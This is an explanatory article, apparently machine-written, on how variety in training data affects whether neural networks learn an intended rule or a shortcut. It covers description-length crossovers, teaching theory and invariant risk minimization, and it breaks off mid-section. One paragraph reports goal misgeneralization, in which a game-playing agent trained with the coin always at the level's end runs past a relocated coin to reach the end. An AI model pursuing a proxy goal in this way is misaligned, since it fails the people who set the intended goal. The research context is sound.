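# Training diversity and whether neural networks learn the intended rule

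## Why the same training data can fit several rules

Training diversity is variety in the data a neural network learns from. Developers often rely on it to make a network learn the intended rule rather than another rule that gives the same answers on the training data. Whether this works depends largely on what varies in the data.

A neural network is a program made up of layers of simple processing units, called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine which output the network gives for each input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a training algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Programmers therefore don't write the network's rule themselves. In the simplest setting, each example comes with its correct answer, called the label.

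The loss is a number that measures the size of a network's mistake. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.014 bits. The training algorithm repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss and makes those changes. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so two networks with identical outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on all other inputs.

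Generalization is how a trained network behaves on new inputs. Researchers usually measure it by setting aside a random part of the collected data before training and testing the network on that part. This detects a network that has only memorized its examples. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain, and it can detect a network that has learned a real regularity but not the intended one.

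### Red balls and blue cubes

Suppose the manager of a toy warehouse wants a network to sort photographs of balls into bin A and photographs of cubes into bin B. The manager collects 1,000 labelled photographs, half of balls and half of cubes. Every ball in stock happens to be red, and every cube is blue.

"Go by shape" and "go by colour" both give the correct label for all 1,000 photographs. A blue ball would distinguish the two rules, because it belongs in bin A by shape and in bin B by colour. An ordinary test on 200 photographs set aside from the same 1,000 can't distinguish them, because colour and shape agree in those too.

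Shape is the intended rule here: the behaviour (or, for a system that acts, the goal) that the designers want the network to learn. Colour is a shortcut, an unintended rule that fits all or nearly all of the training data and fails elsewhere. A red ball is an ambiguous example, since both rules give the same answer on it, and a blue ball in the training data would be a distinguishing example. (The vocabulary comes close to that of Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, who write of "ambiguous" and "disambiguating" data.)

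An example can only distinguish between rules that give different answers for it. If all the balls are also larger than all the cubes, a large blue ball rules out the colour rule but not a size rule, which also classifies it as a ball. Warstadt and colleagues note that any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many rules that extend to new inputs, so something other than the data has to select among them. A learner's preferences among the rules that fit are usually called its inductive bias.

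Real experiments follow this design closely. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape and size always indicated the same label, then tested them on objects whose features indicated different labels. All three types of network relied mainly on colour. Shortcuts can be much harder to guess outside the laboratory. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

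Suppose the manager trains ten networks on the same 1,000 photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. All ten could score 100% on the ordinary test while some send the blue ball to A and others send it to B. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good scores on ordinary tests. They found that such models could behave quite differently on purpose-built tests, even when only the seed had changed. They saw this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

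They distinguish this condition from a worse one, in which the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule can. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. The ink may carry information that the lesion's image lacks, so the network may have to use it to reach the lowest possible loss. The warehouse manager needs only to break a tie between rules that fit the training data equally well, but here the shortcut fits better, so the remedy has to change the data.

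The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labels. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earns nearly full reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use the title phrase for cases where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. One example is the game-playing agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end.

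### Five things that "more diversity" can mean

Advice to collect more diverse data is too vague for the manager to follow. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed some 300 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles. Only about 60% measured diversity, and those used roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. Five senses of diversity matter most for which rule a network learns. Each row below describes one change to the manager's original 1,000 photographs.

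| What there is more of | The changed training data | Errors of the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100,000 photographs, all of red balls and blue cubes | 0 |
| Tasks or types | 200 colours, half of them found only on balls and half only on cubes | 0, though the rule may now need a list of 200 colours |
| Complex examples | Toys in heaps, partly hidden, in poor light | 0 |
| Environments | Photographs from 20 warehouses, all stocking the same toys | 0 |
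| Distinguishing examples | 10 of the 1,000 photographs show blue balls or red cubes | 10 |

The colour rule makes no errors on the training data after four of the five changes. Those four changes could still be useful, because a change can also affect how hard each rule is to learn.

Adding more data of the same kind does the least to narrow down which rule a model learns. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the shapes of objects in images, withholding certain combinations of colour and shape for the test. With eight colours, adding more images of the same kind made the model slightly worse on the withheld combinations. With 216 colours, accuracy on those combinations rose by up to 89 percentage points, and training on a quarter of the data gave better results than training on the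 full set with eight colours. The researchers had expected this kind of effect because more colours would make the combinations harder to memorize and shape easier to learn separately from colour.

In the warehouse, 200 colours would work the same way only if they were suitably scattered. If the balls came in 100 shades of red and the cubes in 100 shades of blue, the rule "reddish or bluish" would still separate them as well as before and be no more complicated. Estève and colleagues divide diversity into three parts, following ecology and economics: variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the examples spread over them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. A hundred shades of red have high variety but low disparity.

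Types can be grammatical constructions as well as colours. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) count the different constructions that can build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" share a construction, so they count once, while "a cat on a mat" adds a second. This kind of diversity can increase while the number of sentences stays fixed. In their experiments, it was associated with better generalization to both words and phrases in new positions.

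The effect of adding whole tasks is harder to judge. Suppose the network must also predict whether each toy will roll. Colour predicts rolling perfectly too, so the new task gives the network no more reason to learn shape. A task that required tracing outlines might, because the network would then already be computing shape and could use it for sorting with little extra computation.

Complexity in the training data can favour either the intended rule or a shortcut. In a dim heap of toys, a ball's outline is harder to make out than its redness, which favours the shortcut of relying on colour. Complexity had the opposite effect in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which varied how many training sentences had a clause nested inside another (complexity) and how many distinct sentence structures occurred (diversity). Nested clauses make it inefficient to track grammar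 by the nearest word, and networks trained on them tended to learn the intended grammatical rule. Greater diversity moved networks from memorizing sentences to following a general rule, but which rule depended on complexity, so a researcher who had counted only structures could have concluded that diversity entrenches shortcuts.

"Environment" has two meanings in this literature. In robotics it means a physical place. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that adding places and objects improved a robot's performance in new settings more than adding demonstrations in each place. *EgoVerse* (2026), which uses recordings of people at work, found gains from more scenes and, when the number of recorded hours was fixed, from more demonstrators. These results concern transfer to new rooms and people, so they do not show which of two competing rules a robot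 learned. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) warns that variety in tasks, robot bodies or human experts may matter less than variety in places and objects, or may even interfere with learning.

Work on shortcuts, such as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), uses "environment" to mean a source of data with its own relation between the shortcut and the label. By this definition, twenty warehouses with identical stock are one environment, although a roboticist would count twenty. If one warehouse sold blue balls, it would be a new environment, and it would expose the colour rule by supplying examples that distinguish that rule from the intended one.

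A network can still learn the unintended rule when the training set includes a few examples that distinguish it from the intended one. If ten of 1,000 examples contradict the colour rule, that rule still scores 99%, and a network can bring its training loss close to zero by following colour and memorizing the ten exceptions. Warstadt and colleagues designed their experiments to test how many such examples a network needs to learn the intended rule, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of an ambiguous training set with examples that contradict the shortcut.

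### Simplest for which learner

Networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn rules that are simple for their architecture and training method. No rule is simple independently of these. Simplicity can be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to state the training labels given that rule. Marty and colleagues point out that the first number depends on what the learning algorithm already has built in.

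Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to tell them apart by position. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image.

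Much smaller changes to the learner can also matter. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image, so that either half predicted the label. Networks with the standard activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) used only the digit and did no better than chance when they had to rely on the photograph. Replacing that formula shifted the networks toward whichever half the researchers chose, on the same ambiguous training set. With enough further training, however, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler half. The researchers had also found the new formulas using images in which only one half predicted the label, so distinguishing examples still influenced the result through the design of the learner.

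A preference for simple rules is not always a defect. If the manager had wanted the toys sorted by colour, the same network trained on the same photographs would have given the right result. Teney and colleagues found that the standard activation function is close to the best available for ordinary image classification, but no inductive bias is best for every task.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

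The question is when more varied training data leads a network to learn the intended rule instead of a shortcut. For an idealized learner, mathematical theory can determine exactly how much data, or which examples that distinguish the rules, would be enough. Real networks may not resemble that learner. Measurements of which rules networks learn most easily address part of this gap, since they show which rule a network is more likely to learn before the data is made more varied.

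Evidence about cause comes mainly from experiments that vary one of the five things and hold the others fixed. Most use small networks and artificial data, and they need many random seeds. In one set of experiments, Qin and colleagues used 50 seeds for each mixture of sentences. The runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0% on the out-of-distribution test, so an average of 50% across such runs would not match the result of any of them.

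Auditors look for shortcuts in a model that already scores well. This shows whether the variety in a large real dataset was enough to prevent shortcuts, but it seldom shows which part of that variety was responsible, because nobody varied the training data.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Two models can learn different rules from the same fine-tuning examples because their earlier training affects which features they tend to rely on. Warstadt and colleagues found that language models could represent grammatical features after little of that earlier training, but needed far more before they relied on those features over surface cues such as whether a sentence contains the word "the".

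## How much data makes the intended rule the shortest description

Once every rule has a length in bits, choosing between two rules that fit the data becomes a matter of arithmetic. The minimum description length principle holds that the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it. Marty and colleagues apply this principle to shortcuts, and their version gives an estimate of how many training examples it takes before the intended rule is the shorter description. (Bayesian comparisons of grammars weigh the same two costs, and so does some work on how language models learn from examples in a prompt.)

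Someone who has the training photographs and their labels can use a two-part code to send the labels to a receiver who has only the photographs. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting labels from photographs, then any corrections the receiver needs to recover every label exactly. Once the receiver has the rule, each label takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability the rule gives to the correct label. This number of bits equals the label's training loss.

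When labels are partly random, even the best possible predictions leave some cost per label. That cost is the same whichever rule the sender uses, so Marty and colleagues drop it from the comparison. What remains is:

total cost = bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example

N is the number of training examples, and the excess is the average number of bits per label beyond what the best possible predictions would need. The total description length includes the length of the rule once and the excess N times. A short rule can therefore have the lowest total when there is little data, even if it predicts badly, but with enough data the most accurate rule does, however long it is.

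### The crossover

Shortcuts are often short but imperfect, like the backgrounds in the Waterbirds photographs, which usually match the type of bird. Suppose the intended rule predicts better than the shortcut and takes more bits to state. The two totals are equal when the extra length of the intended rule matches the extra corrections that the shortcut has needed so far:

N* = (extra bits to state the intended rule) ÷ (extra bits per example that the shortcut costs)

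Below N* the shortcut gives the shorter description, and above it the intended rule does.

Say the intended rule is always right and takes 200 bits more to state, while the shortcut is wrong on 2% of binary labels. The best the sender can do with the shortcut is to give its answer a probability of 0.98. Each label that the shortcut gets right then costs 0.029 bits and each one it gets wrong costs 5.64 bits, for an average of 0.141. Dividing 200 by 0.141 gives an N* of about 1,400. Other error rates, with the same gap of 200 bits, give:

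| Share of labels the shortcut gets wrong | Extra bits per example | N* | Distinguishing examples among the first N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | about 430 | 43 |
| 2% | 0.141 | about 1,400 | 28 |
| 0.2% | 0.021 | about 9,600 | 19 |
| 0% | 0 | no amount suffices | none |

As distinguishing examples become rarer, the total amount of data needed rises steeply, but the last column shows that the number of distinguishing examples needed falls, because each one is more surprising and so takes more bits to encode. In this case, a developer who can add such examples on purpose needs a few dozen, while one who waits for them to turn up in ordinary data may need nearly 10,000 examples in total.

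In the toy warehouse, if ten of 1,000 photographs showed blue balls or red cubes, listing them as exceptions would add about 81 bits to the colour rule. That is less than the 200 extra bits that the shape rule needs, so "go by colour, with these ten exceptions" is still the shorter description. The shape rule would become shorter at about 31 exceptions. With no exceptions, the difference stays at 200 bits however many photographs the manager adds.

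Variety can also reduce the number of distinguishing examples needed by making the shortcut longer. If the toys come in 200 colours assigned at random to balls and cubes, the colour rule has to include a bin for each colour. At one bit per colour, that takes 200 bits, which cancels the rule's whole advantage in length without any distinguishing examples.

Marty and colleagues mention more diverse training environments as one way to increase the description length the shortcut needs per example. They also suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the intended rule's description, since the network has already learned part of the rule. Pretraining could shorten the shortcut's description too, in which case N* might rise or fall.

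### When more data favours a worse rule

More data can also lead a learner to replace the intended rule with a more complex one. Suppose colour has opposite meanings in two environments, and the labels are noisy, so the intended rule gets 15% of them wrong. Encoding the labels with that rule then takes 0.61 excess bits per example. A rule that identifies the environment and interprets colour accordingly could get every label right. If that rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the intended one (an invented figure), it gives the shorter total description after about 8,200 examples. However, it fails in any new environment that it can't identify.

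Marty and colleagues describe a range of training data sizes within which the learner uses the intended rule. With less data it uses a simple shortcut, and with more it uses a complex rule that depends on recognising the environment. They suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a learner within this range, but this is hard to do in practice because a developer would need to know both limits.

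The upper limit exists only if the intended rule predicts the training labels imperfectly. If the intended rule makes no errors, a longer rule cannot shorten the total description by reducing them. The upper limit therefore applies to cases like the ink marks around skin lesions.

There may also be no dataset size at which the intended rule gives the shortest total description. Suppose the colour rule needs 0.81 excess bits per example, the intended rule 0.61 and the environment rule none. Suppose also that the intended rule is 1,000 bits longer than the colour rule, and the environment rule is 1,000 bits longer than the intended rule. The intended rule then gives a shorter total description than the colour rule only after about 5,000 examples, but the environment rule gives a shorter one than the intended rule after about 1,600.

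*When More is Less* (2023) similarly explains how combining data from two hospitals can create a correlation between hospital and diagnosis that a model trained on one hospital could not have used. A sign that a model is using this shortcut is that accuracy rises for patients who fit it and falls for those who don't. A model won't necessarily use the correlation, and added data can improve accuracy for the worst-served group even when it does. In the formula's terms, a second data source adds both new examples and a new rule for the learner to find.

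### Measuring a rule in bits

The figure of 200 bits in these examples is invented. Testing the formula on a real network requires the length of each rule for that network, and counting the bits in the network's weights is a poor way to measure it. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives figures for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training labels. Sending those labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. Sending a network's weights at ordinary precision takes more than 8.6 million bits, even before sending any labels, so by that count the network does not compress the labels at all.

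Their alternative, prequential coding, took 4,100 bits for the labels and the network together. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels, using as many bits as the untrained network's predictions require. Both sides train on those labels, use the improved network for the next batch, and repeat until all the labels have been sent. The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent any weights.

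The early labels take more bits to encode than they would with the finished network, and the sum of these extra bits is an estimate of the rule's length. If the loss fell in a straight line from 1 bit to zero over the first 400 examples, the sum would be 200 bits. A rule is simple by this measure if the network learns it from few examples.

That sum may not be the length of the rule. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that every bit in the message encodes a label and none encodes a weight. They prove that, for a network that nearly fits its training data, the expected excess is at least as large as a particular description length for the trained weights. This supports the estimate, but only as an upper bound. N* depends on the difference between two lengths, so using an upper bound for each could make the estimate of N* too high or too low.

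The measured length also depends on the learner. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define almost the same quantity and include the starting network and the training algorithm in the definition, so the same rule can be long for an untrained network and short for a pretrained one. For codes that describe the weights directly, the length depends on how the code is designed. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the designer of a two-part code has considerable latitude, and that this choice in effect sets the inductive bias. Even "universal" codes, which can express any computable rule, agree on lengths only up to a constant. The constant hardly matters for a very large dataset, but at 1,000 examples it could easily exceed a gap of 200 bits and so change which rule is shorter.

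### The digit, colour and watermark test

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch rules at the crossover the formula predicts. Each image shows a handwritten digit, and the network must decide whether the digit is at least 5. The intended cue is the digit's shape, but the digit is also red or green. Red goes with high digits in one environment and low digits in the other. Some images have a watermark, a column of 32 on-or-off pixels at the right edge that identifies the environment.

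For the lower limit, they drew three-quarters of the images from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. Shape always predicted it, and there were no watermarks. For the upper limit, they made the two environments equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label, and they flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted them imperfectly. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks. A network that memorized all 100 could identify the environment and then use colour to determine the label.

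To estimate each rule's length, the researchers shuffled every feature except one, so that a network could learn only from that feature. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples of this data and added up the excess losses. They then tested each network on the unshuffled data to get the loss per example. From these two numbers they calculated the dataset size at which the shortest description should switch from using one feature to using another.

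Separately, they trained networks on the intact data at many dataset sizes. To check which feature each network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy dropped. The observed switch was the dataset size at which the drop for one feature overtook the drop for the other.

They repeated the comparison while varying the reliability of colour and shape and the number of watermarks. Predicted and observed switches had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, and the predictions were close to the observed sizes as well as correlated with them. A less reliable colour cue made networks switch to shape earlier. A larger set of watermarks made them switch away from shape later. (One figure caption in the paper has this last effect backwards. The main text and the formula agree on "later".)

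This is good evidence that learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network will use when several compete. But the method doesn't predict this from the dataset alone, because it measures rule lengths by training the same kind of network. The researchers also had to know the shortcut in advance to isolate it, whereas developers usually worry about shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Their two detailed experiments examined the lower and upper limits in separate datasets, so neither shows a network switching from the simple shortcut to the intended rule and then to the environment rule.

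The networks also switched gradually, while the formula implies a jump. The calculation compares rules that use entirely separate features, but near a crossover a network can use some features from each. A model trained on slightly more data than N* is therefore likely to still rely partly on the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues acknowledge that they used only small networks with two hidden layers and toy images, since each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. They also note that features in real data overlap and are often only partly predictive, so a learner might blend several instead of relying mainly on one.

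An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), found a related pattern in GPT-2. The researchers rewarded the model for writing positive text when a prompt contained the intended feature and negative text otherwise. A second, misleading feature usually accompanied the intended one. Before this training, they estimated how many bits the model needed to detect each feature. In the task where the intended feature was easiest to detect relative to the misleading one, the model did well on prompts with only the misleading feature without training on any. In three tasks where the intended feature was progressively harder to detect, the model did well on such prompts once they made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, respectively.

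The crossover formula implies an effect in the same direction, although Cruz and colleagues did not test the formula itself. Their results also show a gap in the formula, because distinguishing examples can remove a shortcut without teaching the model the intended rule. All the distinguishing examples in training had the misleading feature without the intended one. When the researchers tested prompts with only the intended feature, the results were mixed, and in most tasks more distinguishing examples didn't reliably help. The model may have learned to handle each kind of training prompt separately. In the task that needed 50%, it seems to have settled on writing negative text whatever the prompt.

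### When a list is shorter than the rule

A learner can also list the answers without finding any regularity. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The intended rule accepts a string of 0s and 1s only if it is a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. The training data contains every string of up to four symbols, and the rule accepts just two of them, 01 and 0011. A lookup table with those two entries is right about all the training data, and it can be shorter than a rule that counts and compares. A learner that picks the shortest description would then pick the table, which wrongly rejects 000111.

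More copies of the same strings wouldn't help, since the table is already right about every one. Adding longer accepted strings would help, because they lengthen the table. Suppose the table takes one bit per symbol and the counting rule takes 60 bits. Once the data includes every accepted string of up to 16 symbols, the table takes 72 bits and is longer than the rule. There are 131,071 strings that short, counting the empty one, and only eight of them lengthen the table. A random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of the eight.

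Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, observed a crossover between memorizing and following a general rule. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). Their account compares solutions by the overall size of the weights instead of by a number of bits. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to answer as confidently when the dataset grew, whereas networks that had learned the general rule needed weights of the same size regardless of the amount of data.

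The researchers then took networks that scored 100% on the test after training on the full dataset and trained them further on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The networks lost the general rule even though nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted it. So the amount of data can determine which rule a network keeps, as well as which one it learns first. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of memorizing and the general rule, which resembles the gradual switching in the digit experiment.

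Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. They call it incomplete because other researchers have seen networks change late from memorizing to a general rule without that penalty. They also caution that a sharp critical dataset size is less likely in realistic tasks, which involve many mechanisms of varying efficiency.

None of these calculations includes training time. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found that small networks learned an algorithmic task in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size and needed more updates with more data. They attribute this to chance patterns in smaller samples that make the rule easier to learn. Their result concerns speed, but a developer who stops training early could mistake slow learning for a preference for the wrong rule.

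A standard theorem does show that a large dataset limits the error rate on new examples of the same kind, for a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. If the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and the learner has 100,000 random examples, its error rate is at most 0.7% with 95% confidence. But as Yang, Li and colleagues stress, two rules that both meet that limit can still disagree on other kinds of examples.

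Their experiments show how large the disagreement can be when a shortcut never fails in training. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One version could read the whole calculation so far, and the other only the subproblem it was working on. In six setups, the researchers planted a signal in the full calculation that always agreed with the answer during training, such as an earlier value the network could copy.

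The networks that read everything scored at least 99.7% on ordinary tests. When the signal no longer matched the answer, they scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and they gave the answer the signal indicated 70% to 99% of the time. The networks that saw only the current subproblem scored between 86% and 99.7% on these mismatched expressions. Both versions trained on the same data, so the difference came from what each could read. Hiding the signal made the shortcut unavailable at any length, which more training data of the same kind could not have done.

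## What theory guarantees about choosing examples, and where it stops

The crossover formula applies to data that arrive in a fixed mixture. A designer who can choose every example may need far fewer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how few with the teaching dimension. They start from a list of rules a learner might adopt, each of which answers yes or no to every possible input. A teaching sequence for one rule is a set of labelled examples that fit only that rule on the list. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that is hardest to teach.

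The examples have to work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with them. Without this condition, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the example 17 meant "rule number 17".

### Multiples of 4

Suppose the candidate rules are "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3" and so on, and the intended rule is "multiples of 4". Even if a designer labeled a million multiples of 4 "yes", "multiples of 2" would still fit all of them. Two examples are enough to identify the intended rule if one of them is a "no". The example "4: yes" rules out everything except "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2" and "multiples of 4", and "6: no" rules out the first two.

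Teaching "multiples of 6" takes three examples. "Multiples of 2" and "multiples of 3" are both rival rules, and no single example labelled "no" can rule out both, because any number that both rules accept is a multiple of 6. In general, the number of examples needed is one more than the number of different primes that divide the intended number. The teaching dimension of the whole list therefore has no upper limit.

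The number of examples needed also depends on which rivals are on the list. Suppose the designer adds, for every multiple of 4, a rule that rejects that one number and otherwise agrees with the intended rule. Each example removes at most one of these rivals, so no finite set of examples is enough. Goldman and Kearns give a finite version, in which one rule accepts every input and each of the others rejects exactly one. Teaching the first rule takes as many examples as there are inputs. Yet this list is among the easiest by the usual measure, which is how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right. A network that follows the intended rule except on one rare input is a rival of this kind, so a modest set of examples can make a network nearly right and still leave such an error.

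Finding the smallest teaching sequence can be hard even with a finite list. Goldman and Kearns show that this problem is equivalent to set cover, where each example covers the rivals it removes and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover them all. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that for some quite simple kinds of logical formula, the teaching dimension grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

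### A learner that prefers short programs

If the rules are all the programs in a general programming language, no finite set of examples can single one out. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The Teaching Size*, therefore assume that the learner returns the shortest program that fits, with alphabetical order to break ties. They define:

teaching size of a rule = bits in the smallest example set for which the shortest fitting program computes that rule

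They count bits instead of examples because a single example can be enormous. The teacher now has to rule out only the rivals that come before the intended rule in the learner's order. If a learner tries "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2" and so on in that order, saying that 6 doesn't fit the rule is enough to teach "multiples of 4", since the three earlier rules all accept 6. But this saving depends on the teacher knowing what the learner finds simple. A learner that found "multiples of 5" simplest, perhaps because their last digit makes them easy to recognize, would learn the wrong rule from the same example.

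Telle and colleagues tried this with a language of seven instructions for editing strings of 0s and 1s. One program moves the first symbol of a string to the end, so 0100 becomes 1000. That example alone doesn't teach the program, because a shorter one that drops the first symbol and always writes 0 at the end also fits. Any other single example also fits a shorter program that always writes the same symbol, either 0 or 1. Adding a second example that starts with the other symbol, 10010 becoming 00101, rules out both shorter programs.

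Using example sets of at most seven symbols, they found 5,062 distinct programs that could be taught, and none needed more than four examples. The example sets were usually smaller than the programs they identified. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for this language.

In general, no algorithm can find the shortest program that fits the examples, since some candidates run forever. Telle and colleagues avoid this by giving every program a time limit. They prove that the learner and the teacher can then both finish in a finite number of steps, for every function that some program can compute within the limit. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (2018) proves that if programs are only penalized for long running times, rather than cut off, the learner's task is still computable, but the teacher's task of finding the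 smallest example set is not.

Real training departs from these assumptions in at least two ways. A designer rarely knows the network's order of preference, and a network doesn't discard a rule at the first contradiction. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) addresses part of the second difference by studying learners that sometimes misjudge whether a rule fits an example. If such a learner misjudges one case in ten, it has a one in ten chance of keeping the rule "even number" after seeing 6 labelled "no". If it sees 6, 10 and 14 all labelled "no", that chance falls to one in a thousand, provided its mistakes are independent. But a network that memorizes exceptions doesn't make independent mistakes, and could keep the rule despite all three examples.

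### Counting environments

Teaching theory requires the designer to know which rival rules the network might learn. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires only data from several environments and a record of which environment each example came from. It treats a network as two parts, one that computes features and a final classifier that uses them to make a prediction. Training minimizes the average loss, subject to the constraint that the same final classifier must be the best possible one for those features in every environment.

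Suppose colour matches shape for 95% of toys in one warehouse and 80% in another. A classifier that uses only colour should be 95% confident in the first warehouse and 80% confident in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. A single classifier that uses shape can be. If the two warehouses had identical stock, a single colour classifier would also be best in both.

Passing the test doesn't always identify the intended features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, the direct causes of the label are the only minimal set of features that passes, but larger sets can also pass.

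*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. In the paper's model, invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features have a relation that changes between environments. The features are normally distributed, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. If the input is a linear function of the features and the learner is also linear, the method finds a predictor that uses only invariant features when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, a predictor that relies partly on environmental features typically passes the method's invariance test with a lower loss, so the method selects it.

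For example, suppose colour and background are two numbers that tend to be high for balls and low for cubes, with equal noise. Colour has strength 2 and background strength 1 in the first warehouse, and these strengths are swapped in the second. Their sum has strength 3 in both warehouses, so a classifier that adds them passes. It would fail if a third warehouse gave both cues strength 2, because the sum would then be 4. If both had strength 1.5, the sum would still be 3 and the classifier would pass, even though the environment is new.

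With 10 invariant features and 100 environmental ones, the method needs 101 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' condition would require 111, even if the inputs contained only those 110 features. Few real datasets record that many separate sources, and nobody knows how many environmental features a collection of photographs has.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) puts the number much lower, at two additional environments, but it assumes that the causal variables are observed directly and that the random influence on each of them shifts in both environments. Neither assumption holds for a designer who has only raw photographs.

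Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the number of environments matters less than how much they differ. They also use a linear model, and they measure separation, roughly the largest difference between environments in a shortcut feature's average value. With zero separation, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. Otherwise, in one version of the model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to:

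1 ÷ (number of environments × separation²)

Multiplying by the number of environments gives the total. Doubling the separation cuts that total to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments leaves it unchanged.

This result assumes that the environments differ in every direction in which a shortcut could lie. Three environments can differ in at most two independent directions, and 101 in at most 100, so the result requires at least as many environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. Even with enough varied data, finding the invariant rule may be impractical. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the rule from a moderate amount of data but, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can.

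The guarantee fails when the data depend nonlinearly on the underlying features, as photographs do on shape and colour. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and relies on environmental ones everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can differ from the intended predictor on as few as four training examples in a million. But it gets almost everything wrong in a new environment that is far enough from the training ones and reverses the shortcut. The method's objective therefore doesn't rule out such a predictor, though training might never produce it.

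Rosenfeld and colleagues add that training environments that cover nearly the whole range of possibilities would prevent this failure, but ordinary training should then do about as well. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the simplified version of the method that people use in practice can miss the invariant features even in very simple problems, and can generalize worse than training without the invariance condition.

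### What a robust agent must have learned

Other theorems show what an agent must know if it already copes with varied conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, measure an agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. They consider local interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others, such as by fixing it or adding a constant.

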